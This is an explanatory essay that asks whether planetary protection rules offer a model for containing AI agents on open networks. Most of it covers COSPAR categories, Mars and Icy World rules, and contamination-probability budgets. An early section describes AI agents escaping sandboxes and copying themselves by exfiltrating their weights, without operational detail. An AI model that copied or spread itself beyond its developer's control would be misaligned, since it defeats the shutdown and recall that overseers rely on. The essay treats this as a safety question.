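# Tiered containment standards for AI agents released into open environments: what planetary protection offers and where the comparison fails

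## What is planetary protection, and why compare AI agents with spacecraft?

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and any life from other worlds away from Earth. Space agencies have practised some form of it since the 1960s. They assemble spacecraft in cleanrooms and sometimes sterilise parts of them, choose flight paths that make a crash on a sensitive body unlikely, and plan sealed containers and secure laboratories for rock and dust brought back to Earth. They take these precautions because life might exist beyond Earth, although nobody has found any yet.

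An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Developers now let agents act on networks that the developers do not control, where mistakes can spread and, in the worst case, an agent can make working copies of itself. Whether rules written for spacecraft are useful for agents depends on the details of both.

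### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic material to another world. Living microbes are the main worry, because they might multiply. NASA's public guide, *Planetary Protection*, also covers dead organic material, which scientists could mistake for a trace of native life.

Europa, a moon of Jupiter, is the standard example. Scientists believe a large body of liquid water lies under its icy crust. A few hardy bacteria that reached Mars might contaminate only the spot where they landed, but the National Academies' *Goals of and Rationales for Planetary Protection Policies* warns that the same bacteria in a subsurface ocean would contaminate an entire potential biosphere. If a later probe then found bacteria in the water, its operators would struggle to show that an earlier spacecraft had not brought them.

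The harm here is chiefly to knowledge. After reviewing more than fifty years of policy-making, the National Academies committee interpreted "harmful contamination" as anything likely to compromise future studies of life and its origins on other bodies. It did not take up the claim that people should also preserve alien environments for their own sake.

Back-contamination is the reverse, bringing possibly harmful extraterrestrial material to Earth. The best-known case of guarding against it is the Apollo 11 Moon landing of July 1969. Ray recounts in *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* that NASA had no plan for contamination by alien life when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing in 1963. By 1966, precautions were a requirement for the whole landing mission. When the astronauts returned, NASA kept them, their spacecraft and their samples in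 quarantine for 21 days.

The original quarantine protocol required the three men to stay inside the floating capsule until a ship could collect it. According to Richard Fisher's *The moments that could have accidentally ended humanity*, which draws on the law scholar Jonathan Wiener, officials worried about the heat and the waves and decided to open the hatch at sea, which let the cabin air out over the Pacific. No harm followed, because the Moon turned out to be sterile. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck* reports an archival study by the historian Dagomar Degroot, who concluded that the protocol looked like a success "only because it was not needed."

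The National Academies committee ranked protecting Earth's biosphere above protecting science on other worlds, reasoning that humanity has no other sustainable habitat.

### The treaty and the policy

Scientists raised the problem of contamination by space exploration before anyone could cause it on a large scale. In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a committee to address it. According to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017), that committee recommended a code of conduct for space missions. When the council accepted this advice, it founded the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) to coordinate space research across countries.

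Planetary protection gained a legal basis in 1967 with Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which covers contamination in both directions. States must study and explore other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", and must also avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment from "the introduction of extraterrestrial matter". Where necessary, they must adopt "appropriate measures" to do so.

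The rest of Article IX requires states to act with due regard to each other's interests. If a state has reason to believe that an activity planned by it or its nationals could cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful use of space, it must consult internationally before going ahead. A state with the same concern about another state's plans may request a consultation, but the article gives it no veto. The treaty does not define harmful contamination or list the appropriate measures.

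Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". If a company wants to land a probe on Mars, its government has to approve and supervise the mission and answer to other governments for it. When an international organisation runs a mission, it shares responsibility with the member states that have joined the treaty.

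COSPAR supplies the detail that the treaty lacks. Its Panel on Planetary Protection, made up of space agency representatives and specialists in fields from microbiology to space law, reviews the science and proposes changes to a common policy. The current version, from January 2026, has two objectives: to keep missions from compromising research into the origin of life and the chemistry that leads up to it, and to protect Earth from whatever a returning spacecraft carries (COSPAR, 2026). The policy sorts missions into five categories by type and target, and stricter controls apply to some categories than to others. The main change in the 2026 version is a single set of guidelines for "icy worlds", a group that includes Europa.

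COSPAR describes the policy as voluntary and not legally binding. It gains force when a space agency adopts it, as NASA does by requiring its own missions to follow its planetary protection rules.

### Agents, weights and sandboxes

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes an action, such as a command to open a web page. A surrounding program carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which writes the next action, and so on until the task ends or someone stops it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act directly on connected systems as what separates agents from earlier generative AI.

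The model is a file of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), for example, describes a self-copying agent that researchers ran only inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a larger host. The host enforced the barriers so that the agent could not tamper with them. An open environment, by contrast, is a network or system that the agent's developer does not control, especially the public internet.

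"Releasing" an agent into an open environment can therefore mean two different things, and much of the comparison with spacecraft depends on which is meant. Often the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the agent's actions reach the outside world. The developer can then stop the agent by cutting off the service, although this does not recall emails already sent or restore files already deleted. In other cases the developer releases the weights too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls this step one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterwards. Launching a spacecraft is more like releasing weights, since the spacecraft itself leaves Earth, along with any organisms on it that might do harm.

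### Three ways onto an open network

An AI agent usually enters an open environment with permission, when a company or a private user gives it a browser, a mailbox or a set of passwords and lets it work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that such deployments rose sharply in 2025 as agents became more autonomous, and that OpenClaw, a freely available agent program, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Because someone decides in advance where the agent will work, a rule could apply before its release, much as a launch licence applies before a launch.

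An agent can also reach an open network by accident. Developers test agents in sandboxes, which can have bugs, faulty settings and connections that someone left open to make a test realistic. The risk is more than theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI published a notice about a security incident that involved the model-sharing company Hugging Face and took place during a model evaluation. *KNOX* (2026), a paper on hardware-assisted sandboxes, cites the notice. Nobody has assessed the destination before an accident, so what matters is how good the barrier was and how soon someone notices.

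An agent could also copy itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines autonomous replication as a model's ability to "independently create and maintain copies of itself". It divides this into exfiltration, which means getting the weights out of the machine that holds them, and adaptation, which is roughly the ability to keep running in a new setting. An agent might instead install a different model to carry on its work. Either form of self-propagation takes the agent beyond its developer's machines, and switching off the original no longer stops its work.

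*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats two ways that self-copying can start as separate threats. A person may deliberately release an agent built to spread, as criminals release computer worms, or an agent may copy itself without being told to. Planetary protection assumes that operators want to avoid contamination, so it has little to offer against a person who spreads an agent on purpose.

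These cases can overlap. An agent with permission to use the internet might begin to copy itself, and so might one that escaped from a sandbox. They still need separate treatment because a safeguard that suits one may do nothing for another. For example, a permit system does not prevent an accident, and a shutdown switch on the developer's servers does not stop a copy running on someone else's.

### The comparison

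Three tools of planetary protection might work for AI agents. COSPAR grades missions, so a Mars lander faces stricter controls than a probe flying past Jupiter. Could developers or regulators grade deployments by the systems an agent might touch, with light safeguards for one that tidies a private spreadsheet and heavy ones for one that could reach a hospital's network? COSPAR also sets numerical limits on the probability of contamination over a stated period. Could anyone calculate and defend such a limit for the probability that an agent spreads out of control? Finally, COSPAR asks for samples that might contain life to be contained until tests show they are safe to distribute or sterilisation makes them so. Could a similar rule cover agents, or the code and data they bring back, when no available test can settle whether they are dangerous?

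The comparison is likely to be useful because in both fields people send out something that may multiply. A single surviving microbe can become a population in a warm, wet place, and a single set of model weights can be copied many times on a suitable computer. The size of the first leak is therefore a poor guide to the eventual harm, which is why it makes sense to put so much effort into prevention before launch. The danger also depends on the destination, since a microbe needs water and warmth and a model needs a machine able to run it.

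Recall is also hard in both cases. No one could filter bacteria out of Europa's ocean or collect every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. The comparison is weaker for an agent whose weights never leave its developer's servers.

The last similarity is deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on reliable odds. COSPAR assumes that Earth microbes are extremely unlikely to multiply on another world, but accepts that there may be pockets where they could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found it uncertain when the abilities that matter for loss of control might reach a dangerous level, and called for more rigorous ways of detecting them. The people responsible in both fields cannot wait for a record of disasters to estimate the odds.

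The two cases differ, however, in what is uncertain. With forward contamination, mission teams know a fair amount about the microbes on board, which they can sample and count, and much less about the destination. With agents it is closer to the reverse, since people built the internet and depend on it but don't know how a new agent will behave. In that respect, releasing an agent is more like opening a box of Martian soil on Earth than landing on Mars, and the rules for returned samples may be the more useful half of the policy.

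Nobody appears to have worked out this comparison in print, so it has to be assembled from separate literatures on space and AI. Comparisons between AI companies and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are easy to find. RAND, the American policy research organisation, looked for lessons for AI in the governance of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not in planetary protection. Writers on the Apollo quarantine come closest. Degroot, as Deccan Herald reports, named AI, climate change and nuclear weapons as fields where people play down unlikely catastrophes, and Fisher discussed the opening of the Apollo hatch alongside misaligned AI in a survey of risks to humanity. Both were writing about attitudes to risk, and neither asked whether the containment rules would transfer to AI. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* applies lessons from the analysis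 of risks on Earth to the protection of other planets, rather than the other way round.

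## How does planetary protection decide which missions need strict controls?

COSPAR's five categories depend on two things: the body a mission is going to and the kind of contact it will make. COSPAR rates a target by its potential for native life and by how badly contamination would damage the research that the policy protects. Contact comes in three degrees. A flyby or orbiter should never touch the surface, a lander or probe touches it by design, and a return mission brings material back to Earth. These are the resulting categories for some familiar targets:

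| Target | Flyby or orbiter | Lander or probe | Added if samples come to Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | I | I | V, unrestricted |
| Venus | II | II | V, unrestricted |
| Moon | II | IIa or IIb | V, unrestricted |
| Comets | II | II | V, unrestricted or restricted |
| Mars | III | IVa, IVb or IVc | V, restricted |
| Icy Worlds, such as Europa and Titan | III, or II if justified | IV, or II if justified | V, unrestricted or restricted |

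### Categories I to V

Category I covers bodies that hold no direct interest for research on life's origins, such as Jupiter's moon Io. Missions to these bodies face almost no requirements. One of COSPAR's example tables lists no paperwork for them, while another lists documentation and trajectory biasing, which means aiming the launch so that spent rocket stages miss sensitive bodies.

Category II covers bodies that scientists care about but where they see only a "remote" chance that contamination would spoil later research. COSPAR defines "remote" to mean that Earth organisms either could not survive and replicate anywhere on the body or are very unlikely to reach a place where they could. Venus qualifies because its clouds are far drier and more acidic than any known Earth organism can tolerate, according to COSPAR's planetary protection panel. A team sending a spacecraft to Venus does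 not have to remove any microbes from it, but must write a short plan naming the places it might hit, followed by brief reports before and after launch, after the encounter and at the end of the mission.

Missions face much stricter requirements once the chance of contamination is "significant", meaning that the body has places where Earth organisms could replicate or spoil the evidence, and some plausible mechanism could carry them there. Neither "remote" nor "significant" is defined by a number, so scientists draw the line between them by consensus.

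Category III applies to flybys and orbiters of these more sensitive bodies. The team builds the spacecraft in a cleanroom, biases its trajectory and sometimes reduces the number of microbes on board. A Mars orbiter team can either show that the spacecraft is very unlikely to hit Mars within 50 years of launch or clean the spacecraft to the standard of a basic lander. According to Spry, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *Final Report of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Knowledge Gaps for Human Mars Missions*, engineers calculating the probability of impact have to consider the rocket's upper stage, the reliability of hardware and software, and the effect of a micrometeoroid strike.

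Landers and probes on the same bodies, such as NASA's Curiosity rover, fall into Category IV. The team samples the hardware to count microbes, estimates the probability of contamination, and lists the organic materials on board. It cleans the spacecraft with solvents, dry heat, radiation or gas, and uses filters and barriers to keep it clean. It may also have to sterilise the parts that will touch the ground and seal them inside a protective cover called a bioshield.

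Category V covers the return trip to Earth, and COSPAR adds it to the outbound category. Japan's MMX mission to the moons of Mars is Category III on the way out and Category V, unrestricted, on the way back. COSPAR's panel reports that European, Japanese and American researchers first studied whether the samples could include unsterilised material that had travelled naturally from Mars to its moons. A mission bringing rock from Mars itself would normally be Category IVb on the way out and Category V, restricted, on the way back, which requires keeping the samples contained. Outbound cleaning matters on such a mission because Earth microbes that made the round trip could be mistaken for Martian ones.

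### Finer grades for the Moon and Mars

The Moon is lifeless, so its subcategories concern chemistry. Orbiters and flybys stay in plain Category II and need no list of organic materials. Most landers fall into Category IIa, and their teams must list the propellant residues, exhaust products and other volatile organic material the lander releases. Category IIb covers landings near the poles or in permanently shadowed regions, where ice can survive. These teams must list all organic materials on board above a total of one kilogram. COSPAR draws the polar boundaries at 79° south and 86° north. By latitude, India's Chandrayaan-3, which landed at about 69° south, would belong in IIa, and the American lander Odysseus, at about 80° south, in IIb.

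On Mars the subdivisions depend on the lander's instruments and on where it goes:

- **IVa** is for landers that carry no instruments to look for living Martian organisms. They must stay below a limit on bacterial spores.
- **IVb** is for landers that do look for living organisms. The team must meet a far lower spore limit, either for the whole lander or for the parts that collect and analyse samples.
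- **IVc** is for any mission that enters a Special Region, whatever its instruments. If it lands inside one, the whole lander must meet the lower limit. If it drives or drills its way in, the team may instead sterilise only the parts that touch the region and keep them clean until they get there.

Europe's ExoMars rover combines the requirements of two classes. According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures with the ExoMars Rover*, the mission belongs in IVb, so the drill and everything else that handles samples must be sterile, while the rest of the rover and the lander need only meet the IVa standard. The rover therefore can't enter Special Regions, which would have required the team to sterilise the complete lander and rover, as NASA did with the two Viking landers in the 1970s.

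A Special Region is an area of Mars where Earth organisms are likely to replicate, or where scientists see a high potential for living Martian organisms. COSPAR has so far identified none of the second kind. It counts a place as the first kind only if the temperature is above −28°C and the water activity is above 0.5 at the same time. Water activity is the vapour pressure of water in a material divided by that of pure water, so it is 1 for pure water and lower for dry soil or strong brine. A spacecraft can also create a Special Region, for instance by warming buried ice, and COSPAR judges such cases one by one.

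Both limits include a safety margin. Doran and Olson-Francis, in *COSPAR Work on Limits of Life and Performance/Probability-Based Assessment*, report that the temperature limit fell from −20°C in 2006 to −28°C in 2015. The coldest recorded replication moved only from −15°C to −18°C in that time, so most of the change came from a wider margin. The water limit looks less secure. In a 2026 experiment that they cite, microbes in simulated Martian soil accumulated DNA at a water activity of 0.34, which might mean they were replicating well below the limit. The experimenters added that sufficient warmth and water activity never coincide on Mars today, so a lower limit might add few places to the protected list.

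### Icy Worlds and the burden of proof

The 2026 policy defines an Icy World as a nearly round body whose outer layer is mostly water ice. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected Icy Worlds, including Europa and Pluto. The previous policy named only Europa and Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, in the strict classes, and placed some others in a provisional version of Category II. Now every mission to an Icy World starts in one of the strict classes, Category III or IV, and a team that wants Category II must justify it. If too little is known about the body to do so, the mission stays in the strict class.

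To earn the lower category, the team must show that no part of the spacecraft is likely to reach ice or water warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. The calculation must cover the chance of hitting the surface, the worst-case angle and speed of impact, and how material could then move downwards. COSPAR's example is JUICE, the European mission to Jupiter's moon Ganymede. Its planners relied on a 2013 study by Grasset and colleagues, which found that material would take at least 7,000 years to reach ice that warm. The study predates the new default, but teams now have to produce this kind of evidence.

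COSPAR doubts that anyone could do the same for Europa or Enceladus. Europa may have pockets of water near the surface, and both moons may vent water into space, so there could be much quicker routes to a habitable place.

The temperature threshold replaced earlier rules for icy moons that treated liquid water as the trigger for concern. Some brines stay liquid below −40°C but are too salty for any known organism to use the water, so a rule based on liquid water would protect them needlessly. Doran and Olson-Francis explain that water activity in ice at −28°C is still well above the 0.5 limit, so temperature alone determines whether Earth life could grow there. Heat from a crash counts only if it opens a path to warmer layers below.

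Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had proposed most of these rules two years earlier. They also wanted every sample from an Icy World to come back under restricted Earth return, but the rule COSPAR adopted allows a team to argue for unrestricted return.

### Hitting Mars by accident

A spacecraft can contaminate a planet it was never meant to visit. Missions to the outer solar system often swing past Mars to gain speed, and a failure could leave one on a collision course. COSPAR therefore applies its limits on accidental impact to any mission whose hardware might hit Mars, whatever its main target. A probe bound for a Category I asteroid must calculate its chance of hitting Mars if its route passes close to the planet, accounting for credible failures as well as the planned flight.

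A similar rule applies to the giant planets. A team seeking Category II for a mission to one icy moon must also consider other bodies of interest in the same system, such as Europa for a Ganymede mission. The named destination sets the category, but the controls also depend on what else the spacecraft could reach.

### Why crewed missions do not fit

Crewed missions to the Moon use the ordinary lunar categories. The policy has no category for crewed missions to Mars, only general principles.

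The scheme for robots limits how many microbes are on board at launch, and that number should only fall afterward because nothing replaces the microbes that die in space or on the surface. Crews are harder to control for because people carry large, changing populations of microbes and keep them alive throughout the mission. Spry and colleagues describe astronauts as "biogenerators" and consider the contamination threat orders of magnitude greater than with robots. Crewed spacecraft also leak, even when they work properly. COSPAR accepts that a crew working on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems, and that nobody can specify in advance every microbe the crew will bring.

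COSPAR holds that the goals of planetary protection should not be relaxed for crewed missions, though the methods may differ. Robots should survey any uncharacterised site before people enter it, and there should be a way to quarantine the crew. One idea is to divide Mars into zones, so that people would live and work in an area that earlier missions had found safe and send clean, remotely operated robots to places where life might exist. This would extend the logic of Special Regions, with different rules for different places on the same planet.

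Spry and colleagues report that the existing guidelines are not precise enough for engineers to design to. Participants in their workshops favoured leaving waste on the surface in double-layered containers built to last at least 50 years, but could not agree on whether to sterilise the waste first. *An airlock concept to reduce contamination risks during the human exploration of Mars*, published in 2023, found that nobody had yet developed procedures or hardware that would let a crewed mission meet strict cleanliness requirements.

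In a December 2025 report on human exploration, the National Academies concluded that current guidelines limit many of the scientific aims of sending people, particularly the search for life, and recommended changing them so that crews can work in regions that might support life. According to Doran and Olson-Francis, COSPAR's panel is discussing a more probability-based policy for Mars that would allow for crewed missions, but has not reached a consensus.

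### Is Mars overprotected?

Some astrobiologists think the Mars rules are too strict even for robots. Fairén and Schulze-Makuch (2013), in *The overprotection of Mars*, argued that costly sterilisation was holding back the search for living organisms. Fairén set out the central argument in a news article, *The overprotection of Mars?* (2013). If Earth life cannot thrive on Mars, cleaning spacecraft is unnecessary. If it can, it is probably there already, after four billion years of meteorites and four decades of imperfectly cleaned spacecraft. He made an exception for missions designed to look for life, which might need some sterilisation to avoid detecting their own microbes.

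Fairén also complained about the expense. He said planetary protection for Viking cost more than $100 million, over a tenth of the mission's budget, and told Scientific American in *Is NASA Too Worried about Contaminating Mars?* that the rules could easily double the cost of a mission to search for life. But he agreed that cost would not matter if the risk were real.

Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, and John Rummel, then chair of COSPAR's panel, replied in defense of rules they helped to run. They argued that the policy already reflected the latest science and was necessary for any valid search for Martian life. Rummel added that the critics had not explained what astrobiology would gain from taking Earth organisms to the regions where they could grow.

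The dilemma is incomplete, because earlier contamination makes new contamination harmless only if Earth life has already reached every habitable place that matters. *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late* (Fairén, Parro and colleagues, 2017) itself argues that any contamination so far has been very limited in space and time. If that is right, clean habitable pockets could remain, and a dirty lander could contaminate one that no meteorite had seeded.

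In their 2017 paper, they made a different argument, that robots should search the Special Regions before astronauts arrive and inevitably contaminate Mars, even if the robots are only as clean as Curiosity. Their main example was a set of dark streaks on slopes near Curiosity, which some scientists thought might be signs of salty water. The rover was not clean enough to sample them. The researchers complained that ExoMars could look for life everywhere except in the places most likely to have it. They also thought the danger of false alarms had shrunk, because genetic sequencing could show whether a microbe was closely related to known life on Earth.

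Rummel and Conley answered in *Four Fallacies and an Oversight*, which the space journalist Leonard David summarised. They denied that Special Regions were clearly the best places to look for life, or that cleaning spacecraft was a significant obstacle to reaching them. They also argued that sequencing would not settle whether an organism came from Earth, because biologists keep finding Earth microbes that are very different from those already known. An unfamiliar sequence from a contaminated site could belong to an undiscovered Earth microbe that arrived on a spacecraft. They warned that dirty robots might spread contamination as easily as astronauts, and that introduced organisms could damage resources that future explorers would need.

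Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2018), in *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, rejected the comparison between robots and people because microbes on a robot, unlike those on a person, die without being replaced. They also cited Rummel and Conley's remark that nobody had confirmed any Special Region on Mars, and asked what the rules were protecting. One answer is that the rules exist because nobody knows, and a place may deserve protection before anyone has confirmed that it is habitable. The critics still have a point, since keeping rovers away from a suspected region also delays the evidence that could show it doesn't need protection. They agreed that the rules against back-contamination from samples brought back to Earth should stay.

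Expert reviews have given the critics some support. The National Academies' *Review of the MEPAG Report on Mars Special Regions* (2015) noted that the main analysis of Special Regions did not estimate how likely cleanroom microbes were to survive and grow there. In 2021 another National Academies committee considered how conditions on Mars kill microbes and said the rules could be relaxed for certain missions, as Smithsonian magazine's *Planetary Protection Rules for Mars Could be Relaxed* reported. COSPAR's panel responded that it first needed better data on how quickly the Martian surface kills microbes and how far the wind could carry them. The 2026 policy keeps all three Mars lander classes. Lyle Whyte, a co-author of both papers calling for looser rules, was on the panel that endorsed the policy.

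## How does a contamination budget work, and can its numbers be trusted?

The spore limits for Mars landers began as a probability calculation. In the 1960s, space scientists agreed on a maximum acceptable chance of contaminating a planet. They treated that chance as a budget and divided it among countries, then missions, then the parts of each spacecraft.

### From sterilising everything to an acceptable risk

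In October 1959 Abe Silverstein, NASA's director of space flight programs, ordered that any payload that might hit a celestial body "must be sterilized before launching". Read strictly, this first rule meant killing or removing every microbe. *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), a NASA history of planetary protection, explains that the agency gave up on the rule because treatment harsh enough to kill everything could also ruin the equipment, and because even hospital sterilisation leaves some organisms alive.

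Once NASA accepted a risk above zero, it needed a numerical limit. In 1962 L. D. Jaffe, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), estimated that the best sterilisation methods could reduce the chance of landing a live microbe to about 1 in 10,000. A NASA conference that July adopted the figure as its goal. The figure was based on what engineers could achieve rather than on how much contamination Mars could tolerate. Jaffe assumed that a microbe released on Mars would almost certainly grow. For Venus he put the chance of growth at 1 in 1,000, so he recommended a much looser limit there, a 1 in 10 chance of releasing live organisms into the upper atmosphere.

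The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman instead started from the purpose of the rules, asking how clean spacecraft had to be for scientists to finish looking for life on Mars before contamination spoiled the search. They imagined a programme of 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments, and wanted 99.9 per cent confidence of completing it. Their article came out in 1965, but according to *A Critique of Current Spacecraft Sterilization Standards*, it had already been the basis for discussion at a COSPAR meeting in Florence in May 1964.

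*Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967) describes how each member present at the Florence study group gave a best estimate for every quantity in the formula, and how the group discussed the results until it settled on a limit. COSPAR then adopted two figures. The probability of a single live organism aboard any lander or atmospheric probe had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the probability of an unsterilised flyby or orbiter hitting the planet by accident could be at most 3 in 100,000.

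These limits applied to single spacecraft. In 1969 COSPAR also capped the total chance that anyone would contaminate the planet at 1 in 1,000 during the "period of biological exploration", the time set aside for finding out whether it has life of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. NASA's planetary quarantine officer divided the American share among missions by type and by how many similar missions were likely to follow. The two Viking missions to Mars first received 0.72 in 10,000 each, or 1.44 in 10,000 together. After earlier Mariner spacecraft had flown successfully, the officer raised the combined Viking allowance to 2 in 10,000.

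COSPAR originally set the period of biological exploration at 20 years, from 1968 to 1988. For Mars it is now 50 years from launch, so it restarts with each mission. This weakens the idea of a budget, because the limits apply to each mission and do not cap the number of missions or the total risk. Ten missions that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating Mars have a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000.

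### The formula

The calculation, now known as the Coleman-Sagan formula, multiplies a number of microbes by the fraction that gets past each obstacle. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* gives a common version:

Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

- **Pc** is the probability of contamination, meaning that Earth microbes reach the planet and reproduce there.
- **N0** is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation.
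- **R** is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive.
- **PS** is the chance that an organism survives the vacuum, radiation and temperature swings of the flight and the entry to the planet.
- **PI** is the chance that the spacecraft reaches the surface, which is close to 1 for a lander and should be tiny for a flyby.
- **PR** is the chance that an organism gets out of the spacecraft.
- **Pg** is the chance that it then grows.

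The product is the average number of organisms that would pass every obstacle. When that number is far below 1, it is also a good approximation of the probability that at least one would.

*Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, a JPL presentation (DiNicola, 2026), lists the Viking project's figures for each part of the spacecraft. One entry covers spores sealed inside the lander capsule's materials, such as its plastics and glues, with an estimated 14 million present before the final heat treatment. The lander was supposed to reach Mars, so the chance of arrival was 1. The project assumed that 1 in 10,000 spores would escape from the material, which leaves 1,400. It put the chance of survival, including survival of the heat treatment, at 6.25 in 10,000, which leaves an average of 0.875 live spores. It gave each survivor a one in a million chance of growing, so the estimated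 probability of contamination from these spores was about 9 in 10 million.

Now change only the last term. After the Viking landings, a National Academies committee published new upper estimates of the chance of growth in 1978, with a different value for each of three Martian environments. Put into the same sum, they give:

| Chance that a surviving spore grows | Probability of contamination from the sealed spores |
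|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (Viking project) | 9 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million (1978, polar caps) | 9 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million (1978, below the surface elsewhere) | 9 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 10 billion (1978, at the surface elsewhere) | 9 in 100 billion |

The 1978 values alone change the answer by a factor of a thousand for the same spacecraft and spores. They change the rules just as much, because a planner with a fixed limit works backwards to find how many microbes to allow. Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the planner could allow about 1,000 live organisms to reach the Martian environment using the polar estimate, or a million using the surface estimate. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) found that estimates of growth had varied by a factor of ten billion between 1964 and 1978.

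### What engineers could measure

NASA tried to replace guesses with measurements. Engineers tested whether microbes would survive a firing rocket engine by putting known quantities of bacteria into engines, firing the engines into a test chamber and counting the survivors. They also shot iron particles at about 9 kilometres per second into spacecraft materials coated with microbes, then examined the fragments that flew off. In other tests, they exposed spores to a near-perfect vacuum and to the temperature swings that the Mariner 4 probe underwent on its way to Mars.

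Even with this work, estimates of the initial number of microbes on a Viking-type lander ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion, which changed the required heating time by more than 20 hours. Charles Craven and Robert Wolfson, who analysed a planned Mars mission for NASA, therefore used a range of values for each input, with a probability attached to each value. Averages would have hidden the worst cases, and combining the worst value of every input would have described a very unlikely event. In one typical output, the chance of exactly three organisms surviving on Mars was about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of 100 to a million surviving was about 5 in 10 million.

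The Viking project calculated that each spacecraft, orbiter and lander together, had about a 5 in 100,000 chance of contaminating Mars, half the allowed probability. More than half of that chance came from the unsterilised orbiter, which might have fallen onto the planet. When DiNicola left the lander's final heat treatment out of the calculation, the probability for the two missions together rose to about 1 in 2. This comparison is more trustworthy than either total because the same growth estimate multiplies the lander's result with and without heating. An error in that estimate would not change the finding that heating greatly reduced the risk.

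*New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* used more detail about microbes and how they might escape, and estimated the probability at 6 in a million for each Viking lander. The Viking project's own figure for the lander capsule was about 1 in a million. Those figures are close by the standards of this field, but their agreement cannot validate either estimate of microbial growth, because nobody had observed whether an Earth microbe could grow on Mars.

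### From probabilities to spore counts

NASA proposed replacing the quantitative policy in 1982, and COSPAR adopted the mission categories in 1984. Landers still needed a cleanliness standard. In 1992 a National Academies committee recommended Viking's, and COSPAR agreed.

Before the final heating, Viking's limit had been 300,000 spores on the lander's surfaces. This became the limit for ordinary Mars landers. The heating was supposed to reduce the number by a factor of 10,000, to 30, and this became the limit for landers that look for living organisms. COSPAR's current numerical limits for outbound missions are:

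| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Mars lander (IVa) | An average of 300 spores per square metre, 300,000 on all surfaces, and 500,000 in total |
| Mars lander that looks for life (IVb) or enters a Special Region (IVc) | 30 spores on the surfaces of the lander, or in some cases only of the parts that matter |
| Mars flyby or orbiter | A 1 in 100 chance of impact in the first 20 years and 5 in 100 from then until year 50, or else the IVa spore limits |
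| Launch vehicle | A 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting Mars within 50 years |
| Mission to an Icy World | A chance below 1 in 10,000 of contamination within 1,000 years |
| Any case without a limit of its own | A 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination during the period of biological exploration |

The total of 500,000 also includes spores trapped between bolted surfaces and spores inside materials such as paint, foam and adhesive. Swabs can't reach inside these materials, so NASA assigns a standard spore density to each kind. When the National Academies reviewed the practice in 2006, those densities still came from data older than Viking.

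The team also estimates the figure of 30 spores, by counting spores before the treatment and relying on earlier tests of how well the treatment kills them. In tests at 125°C, killing 90 per cent of the spores took 10 to 30 minutes on bare metal but 210 to 300 minutes when the spores were embedded in plastics. A 10,000-fold reduction requires four successive 90 per cent reductions, so it would take no more than two hours on the metal and 14 to 20 hours inside the plastic.

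Spore limits are easier to enforce than a probability because an inspector can swab a spacecraft and compare the count with the limit. But the old uncertainty remains, because once a planner fixes both the acceptable risk and the number of spores, the formula implies some value for growth, even if no one writes it down. COSPAR notes that the Mars spore limits came from a probability-based approach.

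### Why spores, and what the count misses

Some bacteria form dormant spores when conditions are bad, and these spores can survive heat and dryness that would kill an active cell. Scientists chose spores as the indicator early in the Viking programme because a treatment that destroys the hardiest organisms on the spacecraft should destroy the weaker ones too.

To count spores, a technician swabs a small area of the surface, heats the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, and keeps it on a standard nutrient jelly at 32°C for 72 hours. Each colony that appears counts as one spore, because the test defines a spore as anything that survives the heating and then grows. The technician then scales up the count to the whole surface.

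The count works well for comparing one spacecraft with another. NASA's estimate for the Moon lander Surveyor II was 40 times those for Surveyors I and III, and staff traced the excess to a dirty shroud that had covered the lander on the way to the launch pad. The count is much less reliable as a measure of how many microbes are on board. Laboratory cultures miss as many as 99 per cent of the microbes in a population, according to the National Academies. Some of those may be heat-resistant organisms that cannot grow on the jelly or need longer than three days to do so. Heating the sample to 80°C also kills organisms that might tolerate radiation and vacuum well.

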